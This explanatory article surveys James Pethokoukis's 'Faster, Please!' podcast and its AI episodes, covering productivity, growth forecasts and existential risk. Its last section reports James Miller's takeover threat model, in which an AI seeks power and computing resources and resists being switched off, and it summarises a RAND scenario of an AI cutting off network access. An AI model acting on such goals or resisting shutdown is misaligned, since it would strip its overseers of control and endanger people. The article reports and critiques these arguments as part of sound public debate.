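# James Pethokoukis's "Faster, Please!" podcast and its coverage of artificial intelligence

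## The podcast, its host and the case for faster progress

*Faster, Please! — The Podcast* is an American interview show about technology and economic growth. James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington, started it in 2022 and publishes it through his Substack newsletter, *Faster, Please!* The podcast's stated aim is to make the world better by speeding up scientific discovery, innovation and growth. Topics include space travel, nuclear power, housing and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Guests who discuss AI range from investors who want fewer restrictions on it to people who expect it to destroy humanity.

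Each episode has a single guest and usually lasts 20 to 35 minutes. By June 2026 the directory entry for Pethokoukis's *Faster, Please!* listed 95 episodes, released roughly once a fortnight, with a median length of 28 minutes and a total of about 45 hours. The pace then rose to fifteen episodes in about eighteen weeks. *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby*, a July 2026 conversation with a biographer of the AI company DeepMind, was number 98 on Substack, and *Build, baby, build*, released on 20 November 2026, was number 113. Substack's numbering runs one ahead of the directories'.

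Until November 2025, Pethokoukis usually printed a lightly edited transcript under each episode. Since then he has put the transcript in the newsletter's Saturday "Week in Review", and by the summer of 2026 the episode pages carried edited highlights instead. One example is *AI, jobs, and productivity*, his interview with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The highlights are mostly the guest's answers, so these pages reveal less about what Pethokoukis thinks than the older ones did.

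AEI is connected to the show mainly through Pethokoukis, whom the directories name as publisher. He is a senior fellow at AEI, and some guests are fellows there too. He also hosts a separate AEI podcast, *Political Economy*, where he interviewed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about AI in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. His background is in journalism, and the Breakthrough Institute's profile, *James Pethokoukis*, lists jobs as business editor of *US News & World Report* and Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews. The Hub, a Canadian news site, recalled in an interview with him that around 2014 he was part of "reform conservatism", an attempt to update the American right's policy agenda. He made the case for faster progress later, most fully in his 2023 book, *The Conservative Futurist*.

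### The Great Downshift

The book starts with productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour worked, which is the main long-run source of higher living standards. American productivity rose quickly in the decades after the Second World War, and forecasters in the 1960s assumed this would continue. Growth slowed in 1973. People blamed that year's oil shock and expected a recovery, but by the end of the decade government economists were still trying to explain why none had come. Pethokoukis calls this the Great Downshift, and he told City Journal (2023), a conservative policy magazine, that it is the statistical hub of the book. In his account, the flying cars and undersea cities of midcentury futurism didn't arrive partly because the economy didn't grow enough to pay for them. The one real exception to the slowdown was a few years of regained dynamism during the internet boom of the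 1990s, which Lindsey (2024) described when introducing *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised*, an interview with Pethokoukis for the Niskanen Center think tank.

Small differences in growth rates matter because they compound. An economy growing at 1.5 percent a year, which Pethokoukis gives as roughly half the postwar average, doubles in about 47 years. At 3 percent, it doubles in 23. He told City Journal that small gains in many places, a quarter of a percentage point here and a tenth there, could in fifty years separate a $60 trillion economy from a $160 trillion one. He is right that small gains add up, but a gap that large requires a lot of them, about two extra percentage points of growth every year for half a century, or eight of those quarter points. His example of a big win, raising American students' test scores to Canadian levels, would add between half a point and a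 full point, and he warns listeners to be suspicious of an estimate that large.

Pethokoukis thinks the economic slowdown after 1973 was partly unavoidable, because industry had already taken the large, one-time gains from electricity, the combustion engine and the chemical industry. He blames the rest on two bad decisions by Washington, which let research spending shrink as a share of the economy after the Apollo moon program and passed environmental laws without much thought for how they would affect building and invention. In *Reclaiming Our Sci-Fi Future*, an interview with Human Progress, a website about improvements in living standards, he also blamed culture. He said books such as *Silent Spring* and *The Limits to Growth* led people to expect a worse future, and a slower economy made the gloom easier to believe.

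Pethokoukis doesn't claim to know how much each of these causes contributed, but the answer affects how much policy can help. If the old inventions had already delivered most of their gains, faster permits and bigger research budgets would recover only some of the lost growth, and the rest would have to wait for a new invention of similar importance. If policy caused most of the slowdown, reversing it should help even without such an invention. He does suggest that steadier research spending might have brought fusion breakthroughs in 1992 and today's AI thirty years sooner. Nobody can check that, and the AI claim looks doubtful because current models depend on computing power that took decades of chip improvements to achieve.

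In *Build, baby, build*, the law professor James Coleman explained to Pethokoukis how the National Environmental Policy Act came to slow construction. The act requires the federal government to describe the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, which Coleman considers common sense. It began to slow construction when courts treated a flawed review as grounds for stopping the project, sometimes years after the government had approved it. A bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 would send a flawed review back for correction and let construction continue in the meantime. Coleman also granted that the postwar boom had bulldozed whole neighborhoods, which is a good part of why people wanted reviews.

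### Why AI matters to this view

Growth in output per worker comes partly from giving people more machines and partly from training them better. Economists call the rest total factor productivity, and usually read it as a measure of innovation in a broad sense, including better ways of organizing work. If output per worker rises 2 percent in a year and new machines and training explain one percentage point, the other point comes from total factor productivity. Pethokoukis puts its usual share at about half, and he considers it the part that matters for a country like the United States, which already uses the best available methods and can't catch up by copying anyone.

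The biggest jumps in productivity have tended to follow a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Their benefits took a long time to arrive. Factory owners understood the advantages of electricity in the late nineteenth century, but it didn't greatly raise productivity until the 1920s, because they first had to replace multi-storey buildings with single-storey ones and find or train workers who could use the new layout. Computers also disappointed for decades before the boom of the 1990s. Pethokoukis hopes AI will be the next such technology, perhaps along with advances in biotechnology and energy.

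This history is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because its early returns are small. But it also lets a believer explain strong productivity figures as the arrival of the boom and weak ones as the usual delay, so for some years hardly any result would count against the theory.

Pethokoukis most wants AI to help with research. He told City Journal that chatbots could make customer service staff more efficient, especially the weakest performers, and that this would be valuable. But a tool that makes existing work cheaper mainly lifts output to a higher level, after which growth can fall back to its old rate. A tool that makes scientists more productive could keep raising the growth rate, because each year would bring more discoveries than it otherwise would. One explanation for the slowdown in science is that researchers must work through more and more existing knowledge to reach anything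 new. Pethokoukis was already describing AI as a "super research assistant" in 2022, and he said, "It's what I've been waiting for my whole life." The assistant would read the past work for researchers, connect findings and propose explanations.

Pethokoukis's evidence in 2023 was mostly personal. He would list five arguments for or against a policy and ChatGPT would supply one or two more, some of them good, so he could do two or three days' work in an afternoon. That shows ChatGPT made a columnist faster, but it was weak support for a claim about drug research or materials science, which needed evidence from laboratories.

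### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis uses "Up Wing" for people who welcome technological change and economic growth, including the discomfort that comes with them, and "Down Wing" for people who want to slow or limit both. He set out the distinction in a 2022 newsletter essay, *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing*. He describes the Down Winger there as someone who takes stagnation for granted, assumes that any new growth would go to billionaires and damage the environment, and can't imagine what jobs will replace the ones robots take.

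The divide is supposed to cut across left and right. The essay's examples of Up Wing thinkers include the liberal columnist Ezra Klein and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and its list of Up Wing achievements includes Social Security, the Marshall Plan and the moon landing. Much of that list is government work, so Up Wing thinking is not simply a case for a smaller state. It overlaps heavily with what people now call the progress and abundance movement, a loose alliance of writers and policy groups, on the right and the left, who want fewer barriers to building and inventing.

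Pethokoukis borrowed the term from Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a futurist who coined it in the 1970s and renamed himself FM-2030 in the hope of living to that year. *Accelerating to Where?*, The New Atlantis' review of the book, traces the term to Esfandiary's 1973 manifesto *Up-Wingers*. Esfandiary was a founder of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Pethokoukis prefers Herman Kahn as an intellectual ancestor. Kahn was a theorist of nuclear war who turned to forecasting and in 1976 predicted two centuries of growing abundance under capitalism.

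Pethokoukis ties his case for faster progress to conservatism. He argues that a conservative looks after an inheritance, and that the American inheritance worth looking after is liberal democracy and market capitalism, which each generation should improve and hand on. He cites Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born, and emphasizes the last group. He told Human Progress that conservative futurism has nothing to do with nostalgia for the 1950s. He also has a political motive, because he expects populism to lose some of its appeal when growth is good. On this reading, the institutions stay and nearly everything else may change, which is a thinner conservatism than many on the right would accept, as reviewers in conservative magazines said.

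The two labels fit AI less well than they fit nuclear power. Each week the newsletter sorts headlines into Up Wing and Down Wing news, which it explains as "pro-progress and anti-progress". In June 2026 the Up Wing column of *FP! Week In Review #38* included the partial lifting of a federal ban on a model from the AI company Anthropic, and the defeat of a critic of Big Tech in a New York congressional race. This sorting makes sense if opposition to a technology comes from a general dislike of change, but it has no obvious column for somebody who wants cheap energy, new medicines and cities on Mars but thinks one particular technology may be lethal. The Roots of Progress' *Interviews*, a post by the writer Jason Crawford, lists among the topics of an early episode of the show whether risk and safety are a blind spot for the progress community.

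### How AI took over the schedule

The first landmark was Andreessen's appearance on 8 November 2023 to discuss techno-optimism, the view that market-driven technology is the main source of human improvement and should be sped up. In 2024 the AI episodes turned to regulation and distant futures. The policy analyst Adam Thierer discussed regulating AI on 30 May, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed life in an AI utopia a week later. A run of guests on danger and upheaval followed in 2025, starting on 31 January with Toby Ord, who studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. By 2026 the main subjects were jobs and productivity, which the economist Daniel Rock discussed on 28 April and Brynjolfsson on 25 June.

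Three more terms recur in these conversations, and guests don't always use them the same way. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at virtually all mental work. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, told Pethokoukis on *Faster, Please!* in November 2025 that a system could automate AI research while falling somewhat short of AGI. It would have to code, plan and manage, he said, but it wouldn't need charm or a robot body. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at virtually all mental work. According to Pethokoukis's notes to *Faster, Please!*, Mallaby said in July 2026 that it had in effect already arrived, because Anthropic's model Claude Fable seemed smarter than him on every topic raised. That is a lower bar than the usual definition, since it compares the model with only one person. An AI doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI will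 probably destroy humanity. The name is often dismissive, but some people accept it, including the economist James Miller, who came on the show in 2025 as a "free-market AI doomer".

Episode titles give a rough measure of how far AI has displaced the older subjects.

| Period | Episodes | AI | Space | Nuclear power, including fusion | Housing and cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to April 2025 | 40 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
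| Late 2025 to July 2026 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

AI accounts for about a quarter of these 54 episodes. Its share rises from under a fifth in the first period to half in the second, though the second period is a small sample of 14 episodes. The count leaves out the Andreessen and Ord episodes, which covered AI without naming it in their titles. It includes one recent episode, of the seven on AI, that is about data centers and electricity bills and continues the show's older interest in energy and building.

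Pethokoukis opened the Miller episode of *Faster, Please!* by admitting that some readers thought he spent too little time on the downsides of AI. The episode titles somewhat support their view. Only three of the same 54 episodes have catastrophe as their main subject: the interviews with Ord and Miller, and one in February 2026 with the journalist Dorian Lynskey, who writes about stories about the end of the world.

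## AI, productivity and growth: gradual gains or an explosion

The economists and researchers Pethokoukis interviews about AI mostly expect it to raise productivity, but they disagree widely about how much and how soon. In September 2025 Pethokoukis told one of them, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, about asking an AEI economist and the head of a leading AI company earlier that year how AI might change people's lives. The economist imagined AI saving doctors time by writing up their appointments, while the executive thought medical advances would make death optional within a decade.

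Smaller differences than that one still matter. A worker who produces $100 of output an hour today would produce about $132 in 20 years if productivity grew 1.4 percent a year, $146 at 1.9 percent, and $181 at 3 percent, roughly the postwar pace. The two lower rates come from Pethokoukis's March 2025 interview with Skanda Amarnath, who runs Employ America, a group that campaigns for full employment. The half-point difference between them would be hard to notice in any one year, but over 20 years it would make the worker about 10 percent more productive. So an economist can think AI matters a great deal and still expect nothing like what the executive described.

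### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson told Faster, Please! in June 2026 that the returns from AI had so far been "somewhat disappointing", and that he would expect this. His explanation is the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Daniel Rock of the Wharton School and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago. A firm gets little from a general-purpose technology until it redesigns how it works, retrains its staff and, often, invents new products. Official statistics mostly don't count that effort as investment.

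Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100 of output an hour, and it moves ten of them off production to rebuild its processes around AI. Output falls from $10,000 an hour to $9,000 while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten employees' work is valuable, but it isn't sold, so it doesn't count as output. Two years later they return to production, and the new processes make everyone 15 percent more productive than before the project. Measured productivity rises from $90 to $115, or 28 percent, though the real gain was 15 percent. The statistics understate progress at first and overstate it later, so a graph of the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

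In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices, reasoning that investors will pay for a firm's know-how even when accountants don't list it. After adjusting for the know-how that goes with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Besides predicting later gains, the theory implies that firms should be spending heavily on reorganization during the dip and that investors should value the result. The method is hard to apply to AI now because share prices also reflect investors' hopes, so a stock market bubble would look the same as a large stock of hidden know-how.

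Rock also discussed the difference between jobs that are "exposed" to AI and jobs that AI will automate in the episode *The future of work in an age of AI* (April 2026). In research with OpenAI, he counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering quality. Most jobs contain many tasks, so a high exposure score doesn't show whether an accountant will end up with more clients, lower fees or no job. That depends on the tasks left over and on how much more accounting people buy when it gets cheaper.

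Both economists have a commercial interest in this theory. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps large companies plan and measure their AI spending, and in Geekway's *Who's Going to Succeed With AI?* the management researcher Andrew McAfee calls him and Rock "my cofounders". Such a business benefits if clients believe AI pays off only after careful reorganization. That wouldn't be much of a reason to reject the theory, though, because the delay with electricity came long before anyone sold advice about AI.

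Brynjolfsson expects people and machines to work together for several decades, and thinks most of his friends in Silicon Valley are far too quick to predict the end of human work. He still wants preparation for a later period when AI can do almost everything, and worries more about freedom and autonomy in that world than about abundance. He would also greatly increase the budget for economic statistics, which fits his theory about what those statistics miss.

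### Reasons to expect less

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies technology and work, thinks the record of computers should worry optimists. In Pethokoukis's *Why progress stops* (October 2025), he said that if someone had told him in 1995 that computers and the internet would speed up productivity growth for only a decade, he would have thought them nuts. The internet put the world's knowledge in people's pockets and connected inventors around the world, yet research productivity kept declining. Frey would be surprised if AI brought no upturn at all, but he doubts it will bring a huge revival.

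He argues that getting the most out of a known technology and finding the next one require different institutions. Soviet planners could run mass production fairly well because they could compare one factory with another. They had nothing to compare a new idea with, and if a few officials turned down an aircraft engineer, he had nowhere else to go. In the United States, when one venture capital firm declined to invest in Google in 1999, Google found money elsewhere. Frey thinks Americans have since made this kind of exploration harder. He blames protective regulation, lobbying by established firms, takeovers meant to shut down a competitor, and patent examiners who grant large firms weak patents and later take jobs with them.

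Pethokoukis replied that people had called the big technology companies unbeatable, and then OpenAI and Anthropic appeared. Frey largely conceded that a dramatic change in technology is the best way to dislodge an incumbent. Google's own researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and he suspects the company held back from launching a chatbot to protect its search business. If AI itself breaks the hold of established firms, one of the things that ended the computer boom may not end the AI boom.

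Frey also doubted AI's reliability. He said it did well where there was a lot of precedent and badly where there was little. His example was the board game Go, where amateurs in 2023 beat the best programs by steering them into positions they hadn't met in training. AI systems have since solved Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, so a lack of precedent doesn't always stop them. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and most work offers no such check. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, a May 2026 article for Social Europe, Frey calls the work of checking a "verification tax". He says it is highest where somebody is accountable for the outcome, as in law, medicine and engineering. It also rises when AI agents act on their own, because their mistakes can do more damage than errors in text.

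Frey expected no obvious fall in labor force participation within ten years unless AI improved a great deal. He was more worried about pay and status. Satellite navigation and Uber let anyone with a license compete with taxi drivers, whose pay fell by around 10 percent. AI could do something similar to accountants and paralegals. Unlike taxi driving, accounting and paralegal work can also move abroad.

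Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told Pethokoukis in October 2024 that excitement about automation surges about every 30 years, and that the earlier surges didn't bring the upheaval people expected. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), which he wrote with Keller Scholl, offers some support for his skepticism. They looked at expert reports on automation in 832 American job types from 1999 to 2019 and found that the job features that predicted automation hadn't changed, and that increases in automation predicted changes in neither pay nor employment. But the data stop before ChatGPT, and gaps of 30 years leave only a handful of cases in a century. The pattern is a decent reason to start out skeptical, though it provides little evidence about whether the current machines are different.

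Eli Dourado, an economist whom Pethokoukis interviewed the same month, thinks the main limit is politics and regulation. His 2023 essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI* pointed to housing, energy, transportation and health care, large parts of the economy where better software doesn't remove the main obstacle. Even if AI designed a cheaper reactor or an apartment building, for example, regulators would still have to license the reactor and zoning could still block the building. This argument fits the rest of the show more easily than the other doubters' arguments do, since it implies that governments could choose to allow more of the gains.

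### A software intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a group that researches the consequences of advanced AI. In the November 2025 interview, he described a feedback loop that he thinks drove growth for most of history. More food allowed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more food. The loop broke down when richer families began having fewer children. Davidson told Pethokoukis that if computers can do the work of human minds, an economy could again turn its output into more workers, and the loop would restart.

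The quickest version needs no new factories or chips. Researchers improve the algorithms that AI runs on, so the same chips can run more copies. Today the extra copies don't matter much, because AI is not yet good enough at research. Once it is better than people, each improvement allows more AI copies to work as researchers, and they find more improvements. Davidson said a few hundred people now do the leading work on algorithms. He cited an estimate from Epoch, an AI research organization, that running the same AI system becomes 10 to 1,000 times cheaper in a year.

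That range is generous for his purpose, since prices also fall when chips improve or sellers compete. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites a lower estimate, that better algorithms alone make models about three times more efficient each year. Tripling every year is still very fast, but it is a much slower start than a thousandfold.

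Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If the next doubling takes twice as much research, the larger workforce finishes it in the same time and progress stays steady. If it takes only one and a half times as much, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows.

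Davidson and Tom Houlden express this as a single number, r, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). This number is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, after allowing for researchers duplicating one another's work. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes about 89 percent as long as the one before. If the first took a month, an infinite number of doublings would take about nine months in total. Software can't improve forever, so the model also needs a limit on software efficiency.

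The last factor is the initial speedup when AI takes over the research, which they put at between 2 and 32 times the recent pace of software progress. If that speedup is large enough, even a fading feedback loop can deliver several years of progress before it runs down. Overall, they think there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Both figures assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, so neither is a forecast of when an explosion will happen. They also depend heavily on judgment, and the range for r includes both values at which progress would accelerate and values at which it would fade.

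One difficulty is that AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas. Carollo and colleagues say it often consists of many small training runs to test new methods. If the number of researchers grows tenfold but the number of chips doesn't, each researcher has less computing power to work with. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but how much this helps is uncertain, and much of the disagreement about r is over this question.

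A burst of better software would also not immediately produce a burst of economic growth, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" that begins with AI directing human workers and moves on to machines that build copies of themselves. They consider a case for a physical economy that doubles every week, as well as the limits natural resources might set. Almost no mainstream economists forecast anything like this. The first step, better software, is easier to believe, since the Stanford growth economist Chad Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the automation of software engineering seems to be "happening before our eyes".

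### Pethokoukis counsels patience

Pethokoukis has been cautious about the timing of AI's economic effects. In *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?* (June 2024), he thought it too early to know whether language models were a major productivity technology or to say they were fading. By March 2025, in *The Age of AI*, he saw some economic evidence slowly emerging and expected economists to be the last to declare a revolution. The headline of Faster, Please!'s *The End of Work?* (2026) includes the answer "Not Yet—Maybe Not Ever."

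His posts for AEI that autumn made much the same argument as Brynjolfsson. On 30 September, he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* that "patience continues to be required". On 19 November, in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI*, he wrote that firms were still trying to make the technology "operationally productive", which he called a persistent theme in economic history. On 30 November, in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, he wrote that patience was "still required" and predicted that many established firms would eventually learn to integrate AI and that new ones would use it from the start.

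Pethokoukis considered a more dramatic view in July 2026, when he introduced Sebastian Mallaby on Faster, Please! by quoting Mallaby's belief that generative AI heralds the most profound transformation since humans acquired abstract thought. He called this about as pure a version of the "San Francisco Consensus" as there is. In later episodes on growth, he interviewed Dalibor Rohac in September about how growth can defeat authoritarianism and Chelsea Follett in November about life before modern growth.

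The Federal Reserve paper he discussed on 16 November in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution* supports his case for patience well. Carollo and colleagues reviewed data and research on investment, AI use, prices, jobs and productivity, and finished most of the work in June 2026. They found that data center investment had risen sharply and AI use was growing fast, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. Effects on aggregate productivity looked small, and the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some signs of an impact on workers early in their careers. The clearest effect was on prices, where higher software prices and demand for data center parts had raised headline inflation.

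They still think large and persistent productivity effects are likely. Small gains are unsurprising while most firms barely use the technology, so the paper is weak evidence for choosing between the J-curve and Frey's doubts. Pethokoukis expects the gains to come, and wrote that businesses will then be eager to say their AI bets are paying off. A firm that has spent billions has a reason to say so whether or not it is true, so output per hour is a better measure.

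On the day of his post, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, was more hopeful at a conference in San Francisco. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Warsh said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. Warsh also warned of widespread job losses, and of a slump if returns on AI investment disappoint. The president of the St. Louis Fed also called himself an optimist about AI and productivity, but said he lived in Missouri, the "Show Me" state, where people want solid evidence first.

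Forecasters' views are closer to Pethokoukis's than to Davidson's. In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, posted on 21 October, Pethokoukis cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey. About 80 percent of economists, AI experts, unusually accurate forecasters and members of the public thought the world at the end of 2030 would look a lot like that of 2026.

The institute's researchers give more detail in a working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the sample as 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with strong records, and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, looking 5 and 25 years ahead. According to the working paper, the median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic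 growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2.0 percent in standard medium-run forecasts. The extra half-point would make the economy about 2.5 percent larger after five years, a worthwhile but gradual gain.

The surveyed economists also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. They expected little change in unemployment even then. Money and Banking, a blog on economic policy, concluded that the usual job statistics wouldn't show which scenario had occurred until long afterwards. Labor's share of national income was a better signal, since economists expected it to fall several percentage points further by 2030 under rapid progress than under slow progress. All the answers were given before the summer of 2026, and AI has improved a lot since.

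### Faster coding and the case for 2030

Programming is the best place to look for AI's early effects, because programmers adopted it sooner than most workers. But more code doesn't necessarily mean much more software. For example, AI could raise a company's coding activity by 180 percent but its software releases by only 30 percent.

Both numbers could be true if writing code takes a little over a third of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would then raise output by about 30 percent if the rest, including deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it, took as long as before. The example illustrates Brynjolfsson and Rock's view that speeding up one task doesn't transform a business. It doesn't count against Davidson, whose loop starts only when AI does all the research, leaving no slow human steps. Until then, figures for AI-written code could exaggerate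 how much research has sped up.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that point is close. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he defended his expectation of superintelligence by 2030 against readers' criticisms. He agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and for the previous year and a half had argued that they are less useful because they can't learn on the job. But they have become very good in fields where success is easy to measure, and he thinks AI research is one of them. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, after which the systems would soon outdo people at everything.

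One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure, since a system can learn to score well without becoming more capable. Patel replied that the first stage of training already has an easily checked measure, how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Other tests, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematics problems it can solve, don't depend on a particular method. Patel also helped run a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly through filtering and artificially generated text, work that AI researchers already do and that an AI might take over.

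The study answers part of Wu's objection, but it doesn't show that progress on those measures will carry over to jobs where nobody can define success in advance, which is where Frey's verification tax would be highest. Patel also estimates that information technology is only 1 percent of the economy and that well-defined coding is a small part of that. If so, AI could transform its own research for some time before national productivity figures changed. The weak figures that justify Pethokoukis's patience about business would then be poor evidence of whether Davidson's loop has begun.

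## Whether advanced AI could be catastrophic: the host and the guests who fear it

Introducing an October 2025 episode of *Faster, Please! — The Podcast*, Pethokoukis told readers who wanted more about AI's downsides that "today is your day". His guest was James Miller, an economist at Smith College who puts the chance of disaster above 90 percent but otherwise shares Pethokoukis's faith in markets.

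### Miller's argument

Miller was a socialist when he was young, but he studied markets and became convinced that they make nearly everyone better off. He told Pethokoukis that coming to fear AI was like losing faith in a religion. He still thinks most technologies have turned out fairly well, but he objects to AI because it creates an extreme case of what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal. A company that speeds up its research gets the profits of being first, while everybody on Earth shares the added danger. Any company that slows down loses out to its competitors.

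Pethokoukis asked what economists outside California were missing when they treated AI as another general-purpose technology, like electricity. Miller admitted that anyone who goes by past trends shouldn't be a doomer. People easily see the jobs a technology destroys and struggle to imagine the new ones, but new ones have kept appearing. He thinks AI is different because "we're not going to be in control". An army with better rifles is still the same sort of army, he said, but an army run by mercenaries has a new kind of problem. Most of the dispute between the host and his worried guests is about whether AI is one more technology that people will adapt to or an agent that they may be unable to control.

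Pethokoukis asked why Miller was so sure that superintelligence was possible at all. Miller said that GPT-5 had just helped the computer scientist Scott Aaronson improve a result, and that it would be a "massively weird coincidence" if the best humans could do was also the best AI could do. Chess programs went from losing to the best players to being so strong that human help adds nothing. The claim that superintelligence is possible is the best-supported part of Miller's case, and AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics have since strengthened it. But the chess example supports only the claim about ability, because the programs that no human can beat have never done anything except play chess.

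Miller's argument that a capable AI would be dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. He doesn't claim to know what an advanced AI would want, but he argues that it would probably get more of whatever it wants with more power, money and computing capacity, and none of it if somebody switched it off. The easiest way to get computing capacity is to build huge numbers of data centers, which he thinks would probably poison the atmosphere for people. He concludes that an AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to be deadly, and that "if an AI is merely indifferent to us, we're dead".

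Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, had already cited a reply from Marc Andreessen, who considers the idea a category error. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but AI is code that people build, own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that machines will have human instincts, but not to Miller, whose argument requires only a system that pursues some result and can tell that being switched off would prevent it. A better objection is that many useful systems do a limited job and then stop. Such a system has little to gain from seizing power, so Miller also needs to show that companies will build AI that pursues large, open-ended goals.

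Miller's argument also assumes that an AI indifferent to people could kill everyone without meaning to. In July 2025 Pethokoukis discussed a report by the research institute RAND on how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or runaway climate engineering. The report concluded that extinction would take both great capability and determined intent, human or machine. Pethokoukis took this to mean that governments should prepare for such disasters without giving up light regulation. Miller could reply that humans have wiped out other species unintentionally by using their land for something else.

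### What markets can show

Miller also took share prices as evidence that AI would probably work, since investors have a strong reason to get this right. They had bet trillions of dollars on the technology, and the chipmaker Nvidia was then the most valuable company in the world.

Pethokoukis asked whether the bond market reflected this view. He reasoned that much faster growth should create huge demand for capital and so raise interest rates, but he didn't clearly see that happening. Miller hadn't been watching bonds for that signal. He added that AI might destroy the value of money, "in part by destroying us".

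That possibility should also push interest rates up. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer more to attract a lender. A calm bond market is therefore some evidence against both explosive economic growth and an early catastrophe. Share prices don't support the prediction of an early catastrophe either. Most of a share's value comes from profits many years away, so a buyer who expected humanity to lose control within three years wouldn't pay much for it.

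Miller's own guess was that superintelligence was three years away, and he joked that Donald Trump was probably the last human president. Investors evidently disagree with him about whether AI will kill everyone, but their opinion is weak evidence. Nobody can collect on a correct bet that everyone will die, so people who believe it have little reason to make trades that would move market prices.

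Miller has a personal reason to want rapid AI progress. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he describes having a stroke at 57 and finding his health tied to a technology he thinks threatens humanity. He also told Pethokoukis that extinction might not be the worst outcome, because an AI could leave people alive and suffering.

### China and the threat of sabotage

Chinese language models really scared Miller. Any agreement to stop must now include China as well as the American companies, and he thinks people need one to have any hope of surviving the next decade.

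If both governments were as certain of the danger as Miller, they would hardly need an agreement, because neither would gain from building an AI that destroyed it. But a government that sees only a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, whoever builds the AI, may prefer to take that chance itself rather than let a rival take it and collect the reward. Pethokoukis leans this way. In a July 2025 essay on AGI and geopolitics, he argued that it would be much worse for human freedom, perhaps permanently, if China developed AGI first.

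Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, came on the show in May 2025 with a proposal that needs less trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. He had developed it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) discussed on a Lawfare podcast. If one country starts a project that could give it lasting dominance, rivals who can't accept that sabotage the project, for example by hacking the computers that train the AI. If every government expects this response, none has much reason to start such a project.

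The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The threat of nuclear retaliation still works after the first missiles have landed, but sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds, so rivals must notice the project in time and agree on what counts as going too far. Hendrycks regards automated AI research as the main trigger for escalation. This is hard to detect, since Tom Davidson's software explosion could take place on existing chips, leaving nothing new for satellites to photograph.

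A RAND exercise raises another objection to MAIM. In March 2026 Pethokoukis described how RAND had asked players to respond after a Chinese AI called LING MAO closed off American access to Chinese networks. The players couldn't be sure who was responsible for what, feared losing their own options if they waited, and were strikingly willing to escalate. Officials with real cities to protect may be more cautious, but MAIM depends on governments staying calm under this kind of uncertainty.

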